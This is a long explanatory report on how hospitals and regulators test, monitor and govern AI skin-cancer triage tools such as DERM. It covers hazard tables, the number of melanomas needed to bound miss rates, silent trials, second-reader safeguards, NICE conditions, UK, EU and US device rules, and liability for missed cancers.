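
Writing the plan down makes it possible to notice when practice departs from it. For example, a routine audit found that staff had taken a few pictures with an unapproved, non-polarised lens. The size limit also matters, because Earnshaw's hospital accepted lesions up to 2.3 centimetres wide and the earlier results from Birmingham and West Suffolk don't cover the largest of these.

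The exclusions also determine who can benefit. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that DERM can't assess palms, soles and nails, where melanoma most often develops in people with darker skin.

### List the dangerous mix-ups

The next step is a hazard table, which engineers use to find weak points in a design. The team lists each mix-up that would change a patient's care and scores it from 1 to 5 for severity, for likelihood, and for the chance that nobody notices in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough priority. The scores below are illustrative, for an imaginary tool that GPs use on both spots and rashes, with no dermatologist checking the answers.

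| True condition | Tool's label | Likely action | Severity | Likelihood | Goes unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Seborrheic keratosis | Discharge or freezing | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Melanoma | Mole | Discharge | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Cream or freezing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Ringworm | Eczema | Steroid cream | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Mole | Seborrheic keratosis | Discharge | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

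In the first row, severity is 5 because patients in the German registry whose melanoma was misdiagnosed as benign lost about eight years of life on average. If the GPs photograph 2,000 lesions a year, 50 of them melanomas, and the tool labels 2 percent of melanomas as seborrheic keratosis, it will misdiagnose one patient a year, so likelihood is 2. The last score is 5 because, as explained earlier, neither discharge nor freezing is likely to reveal the mistake.

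The team can then compare safeguards. If a dermatologist checked every lesion labelled seborrheic keratosis and recognised half of the melanomas among them, the last score might fall to 3 and the product to 30. But if the tool gave that label to 400 lesions a year, the dermatologist would review 400 pictures a year and find one melanoma every two years. A rule against freezing any lesion based only on the tool's label would add almost no work and would leave the tissue intact for a pathologist.

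Unlike a cost matrix, the table includes the chance that someone catches the error. But multiplying the scores ranks the harmless mix-up in the last row, at 25, above ringworm treated with steroids. A team would do better to sort the rows by severity first and require a safeguard for every mix-up with a severity score of 4 or 5, whatever the product of its scores.

The list should include pairs of unrelated conditions as well as related ones. At Earnshaw's hospital, for example, DERM labelled a melanoma as actinic keratosis. The list should also include common conditions that the tool has no label for.

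### Test on consecutive local patients

Young and colleagues propose that a model in clinical use should separate diseased from harmless lesions in the population it will serve, report high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and give stable answers when the photograph changes slightly. A developer can check stability on stored photographs by rotating them or comparing repeat shots of the same lesion. Testing the other two abilities requires photographs of local patients.

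Those patients should be consecutive, meaning everyone who arrives during a set period. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that all enrolled consecutive patients, but nine of them accepted only certain kinds of lesion. Readers therefore need to know how many patients were left out and why.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the Birmingham and West Suffolk study in a commentary with the same title. DERM had not assessed about a quarter of the cases, and they objected that the study did not break these cases down. Thomas and colleagues provided a breakdown in their *Response* (2024).

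| Why DERM did not assess the lesion | Number |
|---|---|
| Too large for the lens | 786 |
| Open or ulcerated | 693 |
| Hair, tattoo or scar | 588 |
| Network or image-quality problem | 498 |
| On a nail, mucous membrane, palm or sole | 435 |
| More than one reason | 403 |
| Staff couldn't take a dermoscopy image | 153 |
| Previous biopsy or genital site | 19 |
| Total | 3,575 |

These patients went to a dermatologist for review, so leaving them out did not expose them to DERM's errors. But a hospital planning its staffing around the tool needs to know that one case in four will bypass it. At least 651 of these cases were left out because of technical failures, which better equipment or training might reduce.

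Cases without a final diagnosis are a more serious problem. The share of Birmingham cases with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9 percent in the first phase of the study to 8.0 percent in the second, and the share at West Suffolk fell similarly. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. Thomas and colleagues replied that they had not counted such patients as benign, but agreed that more missed cancers might emerge. A hospital should wait for nearly all the results before it judges a tool.

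### How many melanomas are enough?

If a tool misses a share *p* of melanomas, the chance that it misses none of *n* melanomas is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Melanomas tested, none missed | Miss rate that remains plausible |
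|---|---|
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 60 | Up to 5% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

Showing a miss rate under 1 percent takes about 300 melanomas if the tool misses none, about 470 if it misses one, and about 630 if it misses two. None of the AI results in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' review came from more than 140 melanomas, so none could have shown a rate that low.

Few hospitals could collect 300 melanomas alone. Melanomas made up about 2.5 percent of the lesions in the white paper on DERM, and at that rate a hospital would need about 12,000 lesions to find 300. Hospitals with similar patients and cameras can pool their melanomas to measure rare misses. Each hospital can then run a smaller local test for gross failures, such as very poor results with a particular camera.

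A 1 percent limit may also be too strict. DERM would fail it, because it missed about 3 in 100 melanomas in its maker's own data. But experienced dermatologists missed 14 in 100 in the meta-analysis described earlier. A 5 percent limit would be easier to defend. Even then, if a tool's true miss rate is 3 percent, researchers would need roughly 600 melanomas for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate is below 5 percent.

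### Report each mix-up and each skin tone

An overall figure can hide poor performance on one type of lesion. In Birmingham, the second version of DERM correctly cleared 73 percent of benign lesions, but that figure left out atypical moles. Anderson and colleagues calculated that DERM classed only 78 of 193 atypical moles, or 40 percent, as non-malignant. Thomas and colleagues answered that pathologists disagree about such moles, and that both hospitals kept any lesion labelled atypical on the urgent pathway. That answers the safety concern well, but it doesn't help with workload, because each of those patients still takes up a dermatologist's time.

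The same formula works for a single row of the hazard table. If a tool labels none of 300 melanomas as seborrheic keratosis, the rate of that mix-up is probably below 1 percent, even if the tool makes other mistakes.

The DERM study included far too few lesions on dark skin. Only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest skin types. They included one basal cell carcinoma, one case of Bowen's disease and one actinic keratosis, but no melanoma. DERM referred all three, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 63 percent. It correctly cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions, or 44 percent. The figure would have been about 65 percent if it had done as well as on other patients. These lesions may have been harder to assess, but a gap this large should be studied separately. Staff had also not recorded skin type for 63 percent of the lesions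 in Birmingham's first phase, so they couldn't have checked most of their early results by skin type.

Melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so developers will have to gather cases from many countries. Until they do, hospitals should treat a tool's safety for these patients as unproven.

### Run the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool analyses new patients' photographs on the clinic's own equipment, but the staff treating those patients don't see the results. Researchers later compare the tool's answers with the final diagnoses. The trial can also expose failed uploads, slow results and more alarms than the clinic can handle. A fault that affects at least 1 in 100 photographs has at least a 95 percent chance of appearing in the first 300.

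Collecting photographs and analysing them months later is a weaker test, because it can measure how accurate the software would have been but not whether it would have worked in a busy clinic. Researchers used this method in two of the studies in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' review.

The PROVE-AI study by Marchetti and colleagues came close to a silent trial, because the dermatologists recorded their risk estimates and plans before and after seeing the algorithm's score. This let the researchers measure the algorithm's accuracy separately from its influence on the dermatologists. A silent trial of a triage tool would also need to include lesions that nobody planned to biopsy, since those are the ones the tool is supposed to discharge.

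The most useful result of a silent trial is a list of patients whom the tool would have sent home but the dermatologist did not. The trial can't reveal cancers that both judged harmless, which is the verification bias described earlier.

### Test the whole pathway

A silent trial doesn't show how people respond to the tool. An easy first check is to give doctors stored cases with planted errors taken from the hazard table and count how many they catch. This replaces the guesses in the "goes unnoticed" column with measurements. After that, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial. In *Protocol for the MoleMate™ UK Trial*, Walter, Emery and colleagues argued that only a randomised trial could determine how their scanning aid for pigmented lesions affects the way doctors in general practice manage patients, even though it had done reasonably well in accuracy studies.

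*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022) describes a trial at one South Korean hospital that randomly assigned consecutive patients with suspicious lesions to assessment with or without AI. Ivanovic and colleagues report that non-expert doctors named the right condition in 53.9 percent of cases with AI and 43.8 percent without. But when all three of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2 percent.

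In the Dutch trial of a phone app described earlier, people with the app had no more cancer diagnoses than people without it, but more of them saw a doctor about harmless lesions (3.9 percent, against 2.6 percent). The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee, suspected that joining a skin cancer study had prompted people in the comparison group to see their doctors, according to The Hospitalist. Participants were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a cancer or precancer as people who had ignored the invitation to join.

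That trial had about 19,000 participants but only about 50 melanomas. Researchers would need more than 200,000 people to detect a 20 percent change in a rate that low. Trials should therefore concentrate on more common outcomes, such as time to diagnosis and the number of benign lesions removed for each cancer found, and researchers should use pooled data and long follow-up to study rare misses.

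The comparison matters as much as the outcome measured. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends comparing a tool with current practice in the same setting. For a triage tool in Britain, that increasingly means dermatologists who review photographs without AI. A trial that used face-to-face appointments as the comparison would attribute time saved by the photographs to the software. This problem already makes the government-commissioned evaluation of DERM harder to interpret.

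Some hospitals won't be able to randomise patients, but they may still be able to use a control group. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) used a controlled before-and-after design, in which doctors reviewed 144 cases with an algorithm's help and a separate group of 141 cases served as a control. A control group helps to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking at a case twice, but without randomisation the two groups of patients may differ.

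### Add safeguards

This testing will not catch every error, so the pathway needs ways to catch those that remain. The first step should be an image check while the patient is still in the room, so that staff can take another picture if needed. The check should also confirm that staff are using the approved lens.

A second reader is the most direct protection against a wrong discharge. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, second readers found 12 cancers among 1,561 patients whom the first version of DERM would have discharged. They found none among the 1,783 patients whom the second version would have discharged, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could drop the second read for low-risk lesions. In general, Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping the second read until a tool has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites.

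Six months is a poor measure of evidence, because a tool may see few cancers in that time. The second version of DERM met the rule with 76 melanomas, all correctly labelled, which leaves a miss rate of up to 4 percent plausible. There were no cancers among 1,783 discharged patients, which implies a rate below about 1 in 600, but later data put the rate at 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. The hospitals and perhaps the software had changed by then, and some of the early results had still been pending. The 3/*n* formula behind both limits allows for chance but not for missing results or a change in patients. A better rule would set a minimum number of confirmed cancers and require results for nearly every patient.

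A hospital that stops having a dermatologist review every discharge can still have one review a random sample. If there were 27,000 discharges a year and 1 in 200 were cancers, a random tenth would include about 13 cancers, which would be enough to notice a serious rise.

Patients also need clear advice about when to return. In the German registry, patients were usually the ones who uncovered clinics' mistakes, and a confident "benign" result could discourage them from coming back. In a pilot study that Wakkee described, half of 50 patients who wanted to see a GP about a lesion said they would stay at home if the app rated it low risk. Discharge letters should name the lesion the tool assessed, explain that the result can be wrong, and tell the patient to come back if the lesion grows, bleeds or changes.

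Evaluators should then look for patients who don't return to the same clinic. Thomas and colleagues found four lesions from before their study that were diagnosed as cancer only on the patient's second visit to the Birmingham service. Only one of the four had returned within six months, the period the researchers use to define a miss. Matching discharged patients against cancer records for at least three years would find more missed cancers.

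### Monitor the tool and retest every update

Monitoring should cover more than accuracy. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists technical signs to monitor, such as a change in the incoming images; clinical signs, such as late diagnoses and how often doctors override the tool; and organisational signs, such as staff training and use on unsuitable patients.

The hospital and the maker should agree in advance on what would make them stop the tool's use. For example, they might accept a 5 percent miss rate for melanoma and decide to pause the tool after 10 misses among 100 melanomas.

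| True miss rate | Chance that the rule pauses the tool |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

The rule rarely stops a good tool and nearly always stops a very bad one, but it would fail to detect a doubling of the miss rate almost half the time. It is also slow, because at 2.5 melanomas per 100 lesions the hospital would need 4,000 lesions to reach a decision, and some misses come to light only years later.

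Other signs change faster, such as the share of cases a tool recommends for discharge. DERM recommended discharge for 27 percent of its Birmingham cases before an update and 41 percent afterwards. A jump of that size with no update would suggest that something else had changed, such as the phones, the staff or the patients. A hospital could spot such a jump within a few hundred cases.

Each known missed diagnosis should be investigated individually. Thomas and colleagues describe a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert who review the images and the pathology report. In two cases, the first version of DERM had classified a lesion as benign when there was melanoma beneath the skin with no change on the surface. The panel decided that these lesions had been unsuitable for the service, so the remedy was to select patients better rather than to change the algorithm. Makers could label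 misses as unsuitable to make their results look better, so reports should give sensitivity with and without the cases judged unsuitable.

The same update shows why retesting has to check each pair of similar conditions separately. In Birmingham, the updated DERM cleared 73 percent of benign lesions, up from 49 percent, and referred every known skin cancer. But it referred 87 percent of all lesions that needed referral, including precancers and atypical moles, down from 93 percent. In West Suffolk, that share fell from 95 to 90 percent. A hospital might reasonably accept more missed precancers in return for fewer false alarms, but it should make that choice knowingly.

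These figures come from different patients in different months, which makes the versions hard to compare. It would be fairer to run the old and new software on the same photographs and examine every lesion for which their results differ. The hospital could do this in the background before switching over.

### What should researchers publish?

Several guidelines set out what a study should report.

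| Stage | Guideline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Development and image tests | CLEAR Derm, a checklist for image-based AI in dermatology | How researchers obtained the images, patients' skin colour, the form of the output, technical performance |
| Accuracy studies | STARD, for diagnostic tests in general | Who took part, who was left out, missing results |
| First use with patients | DECIDE-AI | Clinical performance, safety, how people use the tool, effect on workflow |

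*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* recommends the first of these and argues that guidance should cover the complete workflow. Thomas and colleagues note that CLEAR Derm is meant for development, not for use after launch. They recommend that makers share a performance report every quarter and publish their results.

A checklist can make a weak study easier to recognise, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. A study could report every item and still have tested only 20 melanomas. For skin tools, the most useful additions to the checklist would be the full table of mix-ups recommended earlier and an upper bound on the miss rate for each must-not-miss condition.

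### Do these demands delay help?

Testing takes time, and patients are already waiting. About one in four consultant dermatologist posts in Britain is unfilled, according to Marsden and colleagues, and a quarter of melanomas are found in non-urgent patients. If triage tools freed appointments as intended, and this led to earlier diagnoses, a year spent on trials would also harm some patients by delaying their diagnoses, although nobody could identify which ones.

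The size of that loss is uncertain. Marsden and colleagues write that a delay of two weeks or more can cut five-year survival by 20 percent, but this claim is probably too strong. Thomas and colleagues cite a 20 percent improvement in melanoma survival after Britain set a two-week target for urgent referrals, but that comparison used historical data, so other changes may explain much of the improvement. Carson's study of 24 NHS trusts found no consistent reduction in waiting times after the trusts introduced AI triage.

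Hospitals can also start to benefit before the testing is complete, by giving the tool more responsibility in stages.

| Stage | What the tool may do | What should come before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run silently | Few failed images, and no unexpected dangerous mix-ups |
| 2 | Move suspicious cases up the queue | At least 60 melanomas, with few or no misses |
| 3 | Propose discharges that a dermatologist checks | Several hundred melanomas pooled across sites, with nearly all results known |
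| 4 | Discharge patients alone, with random checks | Continued monitoring and matching against cancer records |

Stage 2 could help patients within months. However, a patient whose melanoma the tool ranks low will wait longer than before, so the hospital should cap how long anyone can wait. Stage 3 saves some time because checking a photograph is quicker than seeing a patient. Only the last step has to wait for the largest body of evidence, since it adds the smallest saving and makes a missed cancer hardest to discover.

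The objection is strongest in places with no dermatologist to act as second reader. The alternative there may be a primary care doctor, and these doctors missed about half of melanomas in the meta-analysis described earlier. A tool that missed 10 percent could save lives even though it would fail a 5 percent standard. But those places also have the least evidence. Ivanovic and colleagues found few studies from poorer countries, and patients there may have darker skin, different diseases and cheaper phones than the people in the European tests. A short silent trial is therefore more valuable there. It should also check whether patients whom the tool flags can get a biopsy and surgery, because an accurate warning doesn't help patients who can't get either.

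## What do regulators and health services require?

Britain, the European Union and the United States set no limit on how often an AI tool may confuse one skin condition with another. Device regulators check whether a maker's evidence supports the purpose it states for the tool. Health services then decide whether to use the tool and which safeguards to add.

| Regime | What it mainly examines | Does it examine specific mix-ups? |
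|---|---|---|
| NICE guidance on DERM | Sensitivity and specificity for cancer, workload, accuracy on darker skin | Partly: it asks for cases where DERM and usual practice disagree |
| NHS clinical-safety standards | Hazards and the steps that control them | Only if the maker or hospital lists them |
| EU device law | Evidence for the maker's stated purpose | No set list or limit |
| US authorisation of DermaSensor | Whether the device helps doctors decide on referral | No, because the device names no condition |

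### NICE's conditions for DERM

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows English hospitals to use DERM for three years from May 2025 while the company gathers more evidence. The draft had recommended only further research, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The final version permits autonomous use, with these conditions:

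- A health professional checks every case from a patient with black or brown skin.
- DERM's accuracy is under regular monitoring.
- Hospitals add other protections when necessary, such as a second read for all patients.
- The company confirms each year that it is collecting the agreed evidence.

NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't meet its obligations. For most patients, the second read is optional. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence", but it doesn't specify how many cases or cancers this requires. NHS England also recommends that hospitals get patients' informed consent before DERM analyses their photographs.

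The NICE committee saw no evidence that DERM detects fewer cancers than dermatologists do, but neither of the two studies that compared them tested whether they were equivalent. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 percent, catching about three of every five cancers DERM misses. A second read by NHS staff costs £8.20. If one proposed discharge in 300 is a cancer, as in the government-commissioned evaluation, that comes to about £2,500 for each cancer among the proposed discharges, plus the cost of any extra appointments. This seems affordable even if most of the cancers are low-risk, so the shortage of dermatologists is a better argument for dropping the second read than the expense.

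NICE judges DERM mainly by how well it separates lesions that can be managed as benign from all others. A squamous cell carcinoma labelled as actinic keratosis still has a non-benign label, so by this standard the error is safe, provided that a dermatologist reviews the lesion promptly. The guidance gives no error rates for individual pairs of conditions.

The clinical experts who advised NICE were more concerned about conditions that DERM can't identify. DERM recognises six types of benign lesion and two types of precancer. Ruling out cancer in a patient with an inflammatory disease would count as a success in a test of cancer detection, but that patient could leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join the routine queue, where the company says waits can reach 12 months.

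NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) comes closer to examining mix-ups. NICE asks for cases in which DERM and current practice disagree, ideally with the reasons. The plan's examples are lesions that DERM couldn't assess and cancers that DERM found but dermatologists working from photographs missed. The opposite error, a cancer that only the dermatologist recognised, matters more for safety. But a hospital that drops the second read can't supply either kind of case for the patients it discharges.

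The plan also suggests tracking how often doctors disagree with DERM over time, to check for automation bias. A falling rate could mean that doctors have begun to defer to DERM, or that the tool or its photographs have improved. Recording doctors' own diagnoses before they see DERM's output would help to distinguish these explanations.

In March 2026, NICE changed the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from photographs from essential to supporting evidence. NICE could therefore recommend routine use of DERM without a new direct comparison. Data on workload and on darker skin remain essential. The change looks premature, because the existing evidence can't establish how many cancers DERM and dermatologists would each miss in the same patients.

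NICE assessed DERM only for patients a GP had already referred to hospital. Skin Analytics states in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that no regulatory barrier prevents DERM's use in primary care and that the company already runs services there. Predictive values from hospitals don't apply to those services because cancer is rarer there.

### Britain's safety standards and device regulator

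DERM also has to pass NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, links with other systems and ease of use. The clinical safety criteria are based on two NHS standards, DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the software. The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and explain how they control the hazards.

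The standards require a process for managing risk, but the maker and the hospital choose which mix-ups it covers. A hazard log can list each dangerous mix-up separately, like the hazard table described earlier, or it can have a single entry for "missed cancer", which would hide the difference between a missed melanoma and a missed basal cell carcinoma.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. British law has no separate approval for software that works without a doctor. DERM qualifies through the EU's CE mark, which Britain still accepts. Many other AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, on the maker's own declaration. A national commission thinks some of these need closer checks before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

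In 2025, the MHRA set up an independent commission. Its recommendations, described in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (MHRA, 2026), include staged authorisation, in which a new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe in practice. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers, and a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular device.

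On 6 October 2026, the UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA also opened applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock test programme, which will focus on monitoring devices after launch. Accepting the recommendations doesn't itself change the law, so the existing rules governed the decision to roll out DERM in the South East, which Skin Analytics announced the next day.

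Autonomous discharge may conflict with what the public told the commission. Its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients wanted AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", and the commission found that public support depended on meaningful human oversight. Autonomous triage could meet that condition if oversight means regular audits, but not if it means that a person checks each discharge.

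### What the European Class III mark certifies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software into risk classes according to the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

| Class | What a decision based on the software could cause |
|---|---|
| IIa | Less serious harm |
| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration in health |

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. For a Class III device, the notified body examines the technical file, the clinical evidence and the maker's quality controls. The maker must also keep collecting safety data after launch.

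Stanciuc reports that Skin Analytics describes DERM as the first and only AI certified for autonomous use under a Class III mark. The company also describes it as authorised to make skin cancer decisions "without oversight" (Skin Analytics). This claim concerns the device's permitted purpose, so a hospital can still require a second read, and NICE requires one for some patients.

Class III means that a device's errors could kill, so its evidence gets closer scrutiny, but the class is not a mark of high accuracy. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity for melanoma and doesn't require makers to publish a full table of which conditions their devices confuse. Certification also can't show that DERM works with a particular hospital's cameras, frees up appointments or improves patients' health.

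In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which gives autonomous assessments from a standard smartphone. In the announcement's headline, the company credits its AI with catching 20,000 cancers in the UK. The hospital version found cancers using a dermoscopy lens, so the new version needs its own evidence on confusion between similar conditions, especially when people photograph themselves without trained staff.

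The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats medical AI as high-risk, as Górecki and colleagues note. Makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and design their systems for human oversight. The oversight duty doesn't require a doctor to review every case. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

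### DermaSensor's limits in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor in January 2024 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. The FDA limits its use to patients aged 40 or over and to lesions that a non-dermatologist already finds suspicious. The result may help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient, but it must not be the only basis for a diagnosis.

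The FDA also required the maker to test the device further after launch, in groups that better represent the US population. The original studies included few melanomas in patients from groups where the disease is rare. The new tests can show how often the device misses each kind of cancer, but they can't show which conditions it confuses with each other, because it doesn't name a condition.

Updates can change which cancers a tool misses. Górecki and colleagues identify the FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan as one of the main frameworks for skin AI that changes after approval. In this plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance. If the tests measured only overall sensitivity, an update could pass even if it missed more melanomas but fewer basal cell carcinomas.

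Some software that supports doctors' decisions isn't a medical device under US law. To qualify for this exemption, it must let the doctor independently review the reasons for its advice, and it must not analyse a medical image. Under FDA guidance, an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A program that lists possible causes from a typed description of a rash might therefore be exempt, while one that analyses a photograph of the same rash would not be, even if it explained its advice or ranked the possible causes.

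### How "information only" products escape review

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. HTN reports that the MHRA, the British regulator, doesn't treat an AI note-taking tool as a device if its sole purpose is to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to check. Software using similar technology would need review if its maker sold it to diagnose patients.

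The same photograph of a mole can fall under different rules in the same way.

| Product | Stated purpose | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer app | Tells users whether a mole may be melanoma | Medical device |
| Photo diary | Stores pictures so that users can compare them | Usually not a device |
| General chatbot | Answers questions on any subject | Usually not a device |

A regulator can treat an app labelled "information only" as a diagnostic device if it is advertised as able to find melanoma. Consumer law can also apply. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without adequate evidence that they could detect melanoma.

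General chatbots are harder to regulate because people can use them for diagnosis even if their makers don't advertise it. In Bhagwat and colleagues' test, neither chatbot refused any request to diagnose a lesion. The purpose test suits a probe or a dedicated app better than a general-purpose product. Treating every chatbot as a medical device would be impractical, but regulators could reasonably set rules for how chatbots respond when a user uploads a photograph of skin. The British commission has recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify which products it covers.

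The December 2026 study of ten consumer apps has increased the pressure on makers. In ABC News's report, the dermatologist Angela Lamb warned people not to rely on such apps for diagnosis or to decide which spots are harmless. The report includes no reply from an app maker or regulator. The British commission's proposed public register of safety problems would help people compare apps, but it would cover only medical devices, so it would leave out any app that avoided that status.

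### Who answers when no clinician reviewed the case?

In England, the patient would normally claim first against the NHS trust. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that trusts using AI keep a non-delegable duty of care. A trust remains responsible for careless treatment even if it passed the work to someone else. The taskforce's statement is guidance on existing law and doesn't bind the courts.

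The patient would still have to prove negligence and show that it caused harm. Under the Bolam test, which Clyde & Co says still applies, a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support their actions. That test is hard to apply when no clinician made the decision. A court might instead ask whether the trust acted reasonably in using the tool for this patient, with these safeguards. Case law is scarce, so the table gives only likely outcomes.

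| What went wrong | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| Staff used DERM on a sole, which its instructions exclude | The trust |
| The trust skipped the second read for a patient with dark skin | The trust |
| The maker knew of a dangerous fault and didn't report it | The maker, and possibly the trust |
| Everyone followed the rules, and DERM missed a melanoma at its known error rate | Unclear; perhaps nobody |

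The last case is the most troubling because the patient may have no claim even though the harm was foreseeable. A known error rate doesn't prove that the product is defective or that the trust was careless. Britain's product-liability law dates from 1987, and whether it covers software supplied online is uncertain. New EU rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly count software as a product, but a patient there would still have to show a defect.

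NHS Resolution, which runs the indemnity schemes for NHS trusts, says cover still applies if staff use AI outside approved processes while treating NHS patients as part of their job. This protects patients' compensation, but the schemes don't pay to defend staff against criminal charges of gross negligence.

Contracts can decide whether the trust or the maker bears the cost. Guidance on AI note-taking tools, quoted by Pulse Today, advises NHS organisations to set out each supplier's liability, but calls the area "largely uncharted". The British commission also wants contracts to state each side's risk controls, and patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. A contract for autonomous triage should say who pays for a missed melanoma when neither side broke a rule.

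Private clinics may have less protection. Dental Protection's *New position*, a policy for members in South Africa, excludes help with fully autonomous systems and requires a human decision-maker. A British clinic outside the NHS schemes should check its own policy for a similar exclusion. Someone who relied only on a consumer app would have no NHS trust to claim against. They would have to pursue the company, which may be abroad and may have labelled its answer "information only".
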